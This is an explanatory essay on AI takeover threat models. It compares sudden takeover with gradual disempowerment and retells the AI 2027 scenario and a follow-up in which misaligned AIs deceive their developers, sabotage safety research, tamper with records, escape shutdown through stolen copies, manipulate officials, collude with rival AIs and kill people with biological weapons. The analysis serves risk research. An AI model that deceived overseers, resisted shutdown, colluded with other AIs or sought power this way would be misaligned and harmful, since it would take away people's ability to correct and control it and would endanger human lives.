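# How competition among many AI developers could end in takeover by one system or group

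## Two kinds of AI catastrophe, and how one could lead to the other

Researchers who study the long-term dangers of AI have two broad accounts of how people could lose control of their future. In one, a single AI system, or a small group of people who command one, takes power too quickly for others to stop it. In the other, many AI systems spread through business, culture and government over years, and people matter less and less to how things run, without any takeover. Most researchers present these accounts as alternatives, but some scenarios combine them, so that a race between AI developers or a slow weakening of human oversight comes first and one AI or group seizes power later.

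### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the sudden version as the conventional one in the literature on existential catastrophe, which means any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, most plainly extinction. Suppose a company builds an AI that can do AI research. It designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one still, and within weeks the result is far more capable than any person or organisation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes one ending in which the system acts cooperatively up to this point and then takes over without warning. Such an AI is misaligned, which means that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Alternatively, the AI could stay obedient, and the company or government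 that owns it could use it to overpower everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed and named the slow version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI undercuts a firm that keeps its people, so eventually both replace their staff, including managers. Machines come to produce most of what people read and watch. Officials leave more and more decisions to AI systems, until the state works efficiently but citizens have no real say in it. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this requires no plot, hostile AI or single great leap in capability, and that existing trends and incentives could be enough.

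Much of the vocabulary for comparing these stories comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to stop any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom worried that if a singleton were bad, there would be no other state to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people something better. A unipolar outcome is much the same idea, in which one AI, group or state holds power that no one else can contest. In a multipolar period, several AI systems, companies or states have comparable power and none can dictate to the rest.

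What Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage lies between those two conditions. It is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) sets a stricter test, requiring the holder to have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to the early American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947, while it still had no bomb, but the United States did not. According to the post, whoever gets superintelligence first will feel the same temptation, perhaps more strongly, since an AI might manage a bloodless change of regime. But the example also shows that an advantage can go unused, which is a reason to keep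 a separate word, seizure, for the step in which one AI or group actually takes power that the others can no longer take back.

### Why the two accounts look like rivals

The case for treating the two kinds of catastrophe as rival scenarios depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. A takeoff is fast if it lasts weeks or months and slow if it lasts years.

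If one company is three months ahead of another and human researchers set the pace, the follower is three months of ordinary progress behind and can probably cope with whatever the leader has. If AI systems do the research and progress runs ten times faster, the same three months hold two and a half years of ordinary progress. A lead can therefore stay fixed in calendar time while it grows much larger in amount of progress. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the general point that faster escalation may give a party with a small calendar lead a large absolute advantage. Amadori and colleagues report a stronger claim, which they call the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI does most AI research, every gap between the leader and the rest can only widen, at an ever faster rate, and even a small head start becomes impossible to close.

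Slow progress, by contrast, seems to keep any developer from getting far ahead, because followers have time to copy the leader's methods, hire its staff and build defences, and governments have time to notice. The remaining worry is gradual disempowerment, in which many competing systems erode people's place in the world. On this reasoning, anyone who grows more confident that takeoff will be slow and widely shared should worry more about disempowerment and less about takeover.

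Some authors sort AI outcomes this way. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge divides futures into those in which one AI controls everything and those in which many AIs keep each other in rough balance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a catalogue of AI dangers, lists polarity (one agent or several) as a separate dimension. It classifies gradual loss of control as multi-agent because no single agent or event causes it.

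Some authors also hope that having many AIs would keep people safe, which makes the choice between the two accounts seem more pressing. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a ten per cent chance that it will be on humanity's side. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to bargain their way into a coalition, as small states do in international politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the world of many AIs, though they grant that people could become civilian casualties in a long war between the AIs.

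### How fast power shifts, and how many hold it

The rivalry argument conflates how fast power shifts with how many parties hold it afterwards. Carlsmith separates the two. He calls a takeoff fast if it proceeds very rapidly, and concentrated if it leaves one party with much more powerful AI than anyone else. He points out that a takeoff can be fast without being concentrated if several developers advance rapidly side by side. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?*, an overview of seven prominent scenarios, includes one in which takeoff is concentrated without being fast, titled "Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage".

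Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the separation a mathematical form. They begin from what they call a natural first thought, that a single winner emerges if the first power-seeking AI gains power quickly compared with the lag before the second arrives. Then they build a simple model with four lengths of time. Takeoff time, TT, here means the time an AI needs to get free of its developers' control and become able to plan an attack or a defence, and it is the same for both AIs. LT is the lag between the first AI and the second. AT is the time the first AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently remove its rival from the contest, and DT is the time the second needs to put up a defence. Counting from the moment the first AI begins its takeoff, its attack lands at TT + AT, and the rival's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. One winner emerges if the attack comes first:

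TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which reduces to AT < LT + DT.

Takeoff time cancels out, so a takeoff of five years protects nobody if the follower is two months behind and an attack takes a week. The paper also models the three remaining quantities as normally distributed. With an average lag of 60 (days, say), an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent.

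The cancellation assumes that both AIs take off at the same pace, so the model cannot show that speed is irrelevant. Speed could also affect the model's other terms, since, according to the paper, a more advanced AI would probably prepare both attacks and defences more quickly. The model also assumes that an AI attacks as soon as it can. But it does show where the rivalry argument goes wrong. Slow progress rules out a single winner only if it also keeps the lag short or makes attacks slow enough for the follower to get its defence up in time, which it may or may not do.

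### Why the number of winners does not settle the danger

Carlsmith denies that having many AIs would reliably protect people, which weakens the case for treating a multipolar world as the safe outcome. The key risk, he argues, is that nearly all humans permanently lose power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He compares people with chimpanzees, who do not control their own fate even though no single human or institution rules the world and humans constantly compete with each other. If nearly all of the most capable AI systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend, and those systems drive most scientific, technological and economic growth, then the human position looks weak however many systems there are.

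The disagreement with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein depends largely on whether AIs would fail independently. Their ten per cent example assumes that each AI is a separate draw, so that by the law of large numbers about a tenth of a large population will be friendly. Carlsmith observes that the safety of different systems can be correlated even when their developers do not coordinate, because they all face the same difficult technical problem. If developers rely on similar training methods and those methods share a flaw, a hundred AIs may be closer to one draw than to a hundred, and the population could contain no friendly AIs.

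The comparison has a second gap, which matters more for the link between the two kinds of catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a world that ends up with one superintelligence to a world that ends up with many, but a world can be multipolar for ten years and then stop being so. People would then lose whatever protection the balance between rival AIs had given them.

In his chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered how a singleton could still emerge later. After several superintelligent systems exist, a second technological transition could be large enough to give one of them a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to form a singleton. He also discussed unification by treaty. Takahashi, following him, treats a later singleton as a real possibility within the multipolar scenario, for instance if the balance of power changes among developers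 or among the AIs.

A gradual process could also become abrupt. Jedlička argues that the best-known gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that holds them back, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He includes Kulveit's scenario and the "accumulative" type that Kasirzadeh contrasts with "decisive" catastrophes. Jedlička expects people to organise and fight over AI, and expects the path to branch, reverse or jump as a result. This is a criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast, and people might stop the process in time. But years of gradual disempowerment could also end in an open struggle for power, which somebody might win.

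None of this refutes the rivalry argument. A two-stage scenario starts with a race or a slow erosion of oversight and ends with one party decisively seizing power. If no developer could pull ahead while several were watching each other closely, the scenario is only as convincing as its explanation of why one could do so later. For example, an AI might do more of the research, the rivals' AIs might make a deal, or a government might stop supervising the AI systems it has bought.

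### Four questions for a two-stage scenario

In a scenario, a takeover can follow a race among AI developers without being caused by it. Four questions help to tell whether the order matters: what the race contributes to the takeover, who ends up with power, whether the takeover would have happened anyway, and whether the race would have been a catastrophe by itself.

A first stage can cause the seizure, make it easier, or merely come before it. Carlsmith describes how a race could be the cause. One developer takes more risk to get ahead, its competitors take more risk to keep up, and the first then has reason to take even more. If one of them skips the tests that would have exposed a misaligned system, and that system takes over, the race caused the takeover. Ordinary automation is a better example of a first stage that makes a seizure easier. Carlsmith notes that an AI would have less trouble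 controlling automated factories, power grids and weapons than ones that depend on human labour, so a decade of seemingly sensible business decisions could remove obstacles to a takeover without any AI planning it. The race merely comes before the seizure if the seizure results from a breakthrough that a laboratory would have made even without competitors.

Which protections would help prevent a takeover depends on who would take power. In Amadori and colleagues' survey, the "dominance doctrine" assumes that the builders of superintelligence can control it, while the "extinction doctrine" holds that they will lose control. Better training and testing methods might prevent a takeover by a misaligned AI. But the same methods would help a head of government or chief executive seize power with an AI that follows orders perfectly, and preventing that would take legal or political protections.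 A coalition of AIs may also take power. Carlsmith can imagine AI systems with quite different objectives communicating and coordinating against people, and if such a coalition held together well enough, it could take over as a single AI could.

A race may cause a particular takeover even if one would have happened later without it. For example, a slower and more careful developer might have built a system with the same hidden flaw five years later. Ending the race would then delay the takeover by five years, and how much that helped would depend largely on whether researchers used the time to find the flaw.

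Which stage causes the catastrophe depends on how much control people still have when one AI defeats the rest. If they have already permanently lost any say over the economy and the state, the catastrophe happened in the first stage, and the seizure only determines which AI rules. If they are poorer and worse governed than before but could still vote the policy out or shut the systems down, the seizure makes their loss permanent.

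## A race between two countries that ends with AI in control: the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about an AI race between the United States and China, written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its developers. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and an AI later kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using it. Comparing the endings helps show which later events depend on the race and which depend on the vote.

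The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

### The race up to the vote

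In late 2025, the scenario's leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By mid-2026 DeepCent, China's leading company, is about six months behind OpenBrain, and US export controls on chips have helped hold China to about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that can do AI research because it wants to beat both DeepCent and its American competitors. A company without rivals might also automate its research, but it would have less reason to do that first.

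By January 2027, a model called Agent-2 has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, meaning progress from better methods rather than more computing power. China steals Agent-2 in February. The President authorises retaliatory cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The theft also makes the project more secretive. New security rules push out staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might talk to outsiders, and Britain's AI safety institute hears nothing about the newest models. The race therefore removes some of the people most likely to raise concerns before any definite problem has appeared.

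In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power, and DeepCent, now two months behind, has 10%. AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25-fold and DeepCent's 10-fold. The Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, and Chinese overtures on arms control produce no agreement.

OpenBrain finishes Agent-4 in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, mostly for technical reasons. Its training rewards success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow area that the developers can check, cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. The race contributes to the misalignment because managers are unwilling to give up performance for safety, but a lone developer using the same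 methods could easily get the same result.

An older model then finds signs that Agent-4 is quietly undermining safety research, and tools for reading its internal activity detect thoughts of deception and takeover that its work doesn't explain. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to its predecessor. Company leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After the outcry, the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether to shelve Agent-4.

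The race matters most at this step. If OpenBrain had no rival, weak evidence of a serious danger would be a good reason to wait, because a few more months of testing would do little harm. With a rival two months behind, the same delay could give China the lead and, as the leaders see it, control over the future. Acting on an uncertain warning therefore looks much riskier to them, even though the warning is just as credible.

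### After the vote to continue

In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, and it builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests rather than to follow the company's rules.

By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and his experts have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. In October the same leaders had argued that they couldn't stop because China was so close, so it seems that leaders in a race can treat almost any gap as a reason to go on.

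The handover of government begins in December 2027. Cabinet officials, military commanders and powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5, and most of them talk to it for hours every day. Officials could probably still switch it off, so it doesn't attempt a coup. Instead, it gives excellent advice, trades favours and becomes hard to do without. According to the scenario, this is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, two and a half years before the killing starts. The process resembles gradual disempowerment, but it takes only a few months and an AI is planning it.

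In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and they accept weapons that operate without human control. China's AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and ordinary regulations don't apply, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Commanders would have much less reason to give up control of weapons without a foreign enemy, so at this point the race directly increases the AI's physical power.

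The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two AIs agree to support each other against people. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The two governments believe that it will serve both nations, but it inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs and has no rival, so the treaty completes the AIs' takeover. The arms race helps the AIs even at this stage, because the governments install Consensus-1 to end it. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its expanding factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

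### What the slowdown ending changes

In the slowdown ending, the same committee sees the same evidence but votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and the members' own fears. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who establish that Agent-4 has been lying about its work, and the company shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it is much weaker. It speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December 2027 DeepCent has caught up.

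OpenBrain recovers because the government helps it get more computing power. In November the President uses emergency powers to close the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028 OpenBrain is making progress at 200 times the ordinary rate, compared with 150 times for DeepCent.

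The race continues throughout. Diplomats discuss a treaty in December and achieve nothing, and in February the President chooses a strategy that the AI Futures Project labels "We win, they lose". There is again an arms build-up, a secret bargain between American and Chinese AIs, and a Consensus-1. DeepCent never pauses, so China's AI is misaligned in this ending too, and it betrays the Chinese government. But the American AI now works for the people who built it. The endings therefore diverge over whether OpenBrain lets an AI under suspicion design the next one, rather than over whether to race.

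The two endings also differ in technical luck, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the vote. In the slowdown ending, researchers produce an aligned model by January 2028, about three months after the vote. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this rests on optimistic assumptions, and a note explains that this ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. If the researchers had failed after the slowdown, OpenBrain would have faced the same decision again a few months later, with its lead gone.

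The more successful ending still leaves a committee of perhaps ten to twenty officials and executives in control of the most powerful AI in the world, and the story leaves open whether they give up that control. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same team, describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### Would leaders continue after such a warning?

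In the scenario, the committee's vote is close enough that two members changing sides would reverse the result. That seems fair, given how little anyone knows about what real leaders would do. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, has said that he read the scenario. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer shows that the argument about a rival matters to at least one person who might have to make the decision, though it doesn't show that he would vote to continue.

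The refusal of China's offer in November is harder to believe than the October vote. The choice in October was to stop alone or carry on, but by November China is offering to stop as well, OpenBrain is ahead, most Americans want talks, and the press has already reported that the company's AI may be out of control. The story's explanation is that nothing bad has happened since the vote and that Agent-5 is skilled at winning trust. These reasons could be enough, but they mean the race alone no longer explains the decision. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a related point about real policy, warning that if the two countries discuss AI only as a rivalry, they may miss one of the few areas where they can still cooperate.

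Neither ending includes the deal that Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since argued for. In July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, they called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with AI companies open about everything except the trained models themselves. Their accompanying scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately somewhat optimistic about government, because it assumes that the government follows his team's recommendations. So his team regards a treaty as possible and desirable but hasn't forecast that leaders will sign one.

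The company may also get no warning at all. *AI 2027* says in a margin note that it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4, since it is already somewhat superhuman at the relevant work and a real company might put little effort into looking. In that version the committee never votes, and even a company with no rivals might carry on. The race would then matter mainly through its earlier effects, such as the lack of time for testing and the loss of staff who might have looked harder.

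### Is a lead of a few months enough?

At OpenBrain's pace between June and August 2027, a two-month lead equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. The gap in capability is smaller than that suggests, because about half of AI progress comes from computing power, which is growing no faster than usual.

But the leader doesn't use its lead to defeat the follower in either ending. In the race ending, Agent-5 is far ahead of DeepCent-2 in 2028 but still chooses to bargain rather than fight. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up its whole lead and regains it with computing power. The lead matters more for its effect on people. Because of it, the committee comes to believe that stopping is dangerous, and the President later comes to believe that stopping is unnecessary. Showing that three months isn't enough for a decisive strategic advantage would therefore not refute most of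 the race ending.

The top American companies have so far been closer together than they are in the story. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated the gap between them at zero to two months, compared with three to nine in the story. A smaller gap makes it less likely that one company could pull far ahead. But it also makes a company that pauses more likely to fall behind, so the pressure to ignore a warning could be worse. A 2026 follow-up from the same team, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind.

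How much the lead matters also depends on how fast AI improves. In the scenario, AIs go from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating people at everything during 2027. The AI Futures Project thought this progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. If it took five years, a two-month lead would amount to far less progress, and the public, Congress and foreign governments would have years rather than weeks to react to the leaked memo.

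### Can hundreds of thousands of copies act as one agent?

The race ending requires Agent-4 to act as a single party with one plan. According to the AI Futures Project, individual copies don't mind being switched off, since it happens constantly in ordinary work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, much as companies and governments do. However, companies and governments also have factions, careerists and whistleblowers, and in the scenario a whistleblower at OpenBrain goes to the press.

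The slowdown ending makes the collective look quite fragile. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, forcing them to message each other in English. Researchers then question isolated copies about their work and get contradictory answers, which give them enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. In the race ending, then, the copies act as a single agent partly because the company gave them a private channel and left it open. Closing that channel would make it harder for the copies of a misaligned AI to act together, even if nobody knew how to give it better goals.

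One agent could also become two when Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 has to build a more capable AI that keeps its maker's goals, which its own developers failed to do. It has 300,000 copies thinking at 60 times human speed, far more labour than OpenBrain's roughly ten human alignment researchers. It also simplifies the task by giving Agent-5 one aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. But Agent-4 doesn't fully understand its own tangled goals, and the AI Futures Project concedes that aligning a successor might be difficult. If Agent-4 failed, it would lose power to Agent-5 much as people had lost power to Agent-4. People might gain nothing from that, but an AI that expected to fail would have reason to stall or look for an alternative, and the handover would go less smoothly than in the scenario.

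### How the forecast has held up

By early 2026 the authors could compare their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the pace in the story, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but the authors trust that figure less because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. If progress continued at 65% of the pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

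One reader commented on the grading that benchmarks and revenue are easy to score, but nobody can score a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. This objection seems right, and it applies to the steps that matter most to the scenario's race ending. Figures for the pace of progress are not evidence of how a committee would vote or whether Agent-4 would deceive it.

Even the measures of speed are disputed. The whole takeoff depends on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research inside AI companies. An outside assessment discussed on the blog Second Thoughts singled out a score of just 17% for uplift. The graders' side replied that the score was low mainly because they had changed their minds about the absolute level of uplift, and much less because uplift was growing slowly. According to the AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* started from too high an estimate for early 2025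 because the evaluation group METR had not yet published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. The project now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of that year. The score is therefore arguably too low as a measure of the trend, but the scenario also began with AI contributing more to research than it really did.

The authors' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. They moved later during 2025, when the Irish Examiner reported a revision that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines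 Update* (2026), which came out after *Plan A*, shortened the forecasts slightly again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them. Meanwhile, AI companies' revenue exceeds the scenario's figures by a wider margin than it did when the authors graded their predictions.

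## Several near-equal companies, and AIs that strike a deal

In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, leads the race, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, either takes control or lets people switch it off. Steven Veld changed both assumptions in the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* OpenBrain now has two close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind, while DeepCent in China trails by six months. Agent-4 resists its shutdown. People don't defeat the misaligned AIs, and three AIs divide the future among themselves and build a fourth to enforce the agreement.

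Veld kept the 2027 dates to make comparison easier, but he thinks events could unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. He also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important than in *AI 2027*. The closer race therefore doesn't account for every difference between the two stories.

### How Agent-4 outlives its shutdown

Early in 2027, OpenBrain and then NeuroMorph let their models reason in an internal code that people can't read, which makes the models more capable. Elaris finds that this makes bad behaviour harder to catch, and for now keeps its own model's reasoning in readable text. All three companies hurry products to market, partly because they need money for more computing power. A hospital network then uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses its drugs. The model removes a safety check to make the software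 faster, knowing this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris devotes 7% and OpenBrain 3%.

In September OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, which expects its developers to discover its real goals and makes sure that Chinese hackers obtain a copy of it. DeepCent's own AI, which is also misaligned, agrees to work with the copy. Renamed Deep-2, it soon becomes nearly as capable. When the safety team's memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's records, so the human experts get an ambiguous result. The President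 shuts Agent-4 down anyway, and China also stops running it, but by then it has copies elsewhere.

The United States has fallen behind China, so the President has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris, which devotes a fifth of its total to alignment and control. Agent-4 looks for governments that will run it. It makes itself publicly available and tells the leaders of several dozen countries that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Washington threatens sanctions against any country that hosts Agent-4. It also offers 15% of America's AI computing power, to be shared among governments that open their large data centres to inspection, and gives the closest allies votes on the most serious decisions. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks.

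The race contributes most to a takeover at this point. These governments can side with Agent-4 without trusting it, as long as they fear it less than they fear a United States with superintelligence. The American offer would still leave them dependent on American computers. The prospect of one country dominating the rest therefore gives a misaligned AI allies, and the closer that outcome seems, the more attractive Agent-4 becomes to countries that expect to lose.

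### From a bid for control to a settlement

By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have gained influence over weapons in several countries and begun to acquire biological weapons. They still estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. But American computing power will soon make Elara-3 far more capable than either of them, so they decide to escalate the crisis now rather than wait.

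On 4 December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that continued American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has narrowly regained the lead and is tempted to continue anyway. Elara-3 advises against it because the AIs behind many of these threats don't fear retaliation as human leaders do. The Americans destroy much of Iran's drone force and go no further.

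Because of that restraint, Agent-4 and Deep-2 now think they probably won't get the much wider war they needed to cripple society's defences, so they contact Elara-3 and propose terms. Their poor odds also influenced the decision but weren't enough alone, since the two AIs had made the 10% estimate before the drone strike and chose to gamble first.

Under the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 give up any claim to Earth. Deep-2 gets half of space and Agent-4 gets a quarter, because Deep-2 has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. Elara-3 holds the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Governments publicly sign a treaty to limit AI development, and the three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both the treaty and the division of space. Only the highest-level US government officials know about the division.

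Consensus-1 needs new chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the meantime, countries switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, at great cost to their economies. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

### Why rivals might prefer a deal

War destroys things the two sides could have shared. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard model to show why this usually favours peace. Suppose one side has a chance p of winning, and war would destroy a fraction d of what they are fighting over. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. These add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves an extra d to share. Both sides gain from any deal that gives the first side more than p(1 − d) but less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

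In Veld's scenario, the misaligned AIs have a 10% chance of winning a war. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a figure assumed here for illustration, the AIs could expect 8% from fighting and the human side 72%. Both would then gain from a deal that gave the AIs between 8% and 28%, but in the scenario the AIs get 75%. The destruction from a war can therefore explain why the two sides settle, but with these numbers it can't explain such lopsided terms. The human side would prefer 25% to a fight it has a 90% chance of winning only if the war would destroy more than 72% of the prize.

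Different attitudes to risk could explain much of the gap. Elara-3, like the people it represents, would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk losing everything, and it also wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Someone who thinks a quarter of the universe is nearly as good as all of it would give up a lot to avoid a one-in-ten chance of ruin. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care much more about the total amount, and they expect the United States to outcompete them if they do nothing. Jesse Clifton observes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that risk-seeking agents are more willing to risk the losses of a conflict. That makes war more likely, but it can also get an agent better terms by making its threats more believable. The two sides also want different things, since the misaligned AIs care little about Earth, where everyone on the human side lives. And even if the takeover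 has a 90% chance of failing, people have a lower chance of coming through the war in good shape, because a failed takeover could still do them great harm.

Each side also wants to stop the other from going back on the deal. In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trade involves haggling and enforcing contracts. A merger avoids much of that, but the owners must then make sure the managers act in their interest. AIs might avoid both problems by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and handing all their assets to it. Each would only need to check the new AI while it was being built, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way.

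The AIs in the AI Futures Project scenario don't go that far. In October, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI combine their copies into one interdependent group, and cooperation remains worthwhile because neither can seize power alone. In December they need a stronger arrangement, because Elara-3 could soon become powerful enough to defeat them both. Consensus-1 gives them a guarantee while letting each keep its own goals. Veld compares it to a government that people accept so that it will stop their neighbours from stealing.

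Elara-3 is an awkward partner in such a deal. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post on the same idea, argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which could refuse the deal or change Elara-3 afterwards, so the other two can't rely much on its promise alone. A separate enforcer solves that problem only once it is running. Until then, Agent-4 and Deep-2 depend on American officials keeping their side of the deal.

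### What could break the deal

Formal research generally treats war as failed bargaining with three possible causes (Powell, 2006, *War as a Commitment Problem*). The sides may know different things, the prize may be impossible to divide, or one side may be unable to commit to an agreement. Space is easy to divide, but the other two causes could apply here.

Suppose Agent-4 and Deep-2 believed they had a 40% chance of winning, while the Americans still thought it was 10%. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), the AIs would want at least 32% and the Americans at least 72%. Those shares total 104%, so no division could satisfy both. No deal is possible once the AIs' estimate exceeds the Americans' by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points in this example. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely between people and AIs, because AI abilities are hard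 to measure, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and both sides have reason to bluff. His paper concerns AIs of roughly human ability in conflict with people, and two superhuman AIs might judge each other more accurately.

Even very capable AIs would have reason to hide things. One reader of the AI Futures Project scenario pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove their strength to get good terms while trying to keep their weapons secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies a possible solution, in which an agent reveals its secrets only if the other has bound itself to a particular agreement. Clifton also imagines AIs letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires, which would work only if each side could tell a genuine copy from a decoy. In Veld's scenario, the problem continues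 after the treaty. Intelligence agencies must hope that undeclared computing power stays below 5% of the world total, and the United States begins mass surveillance to look for biological weapons.

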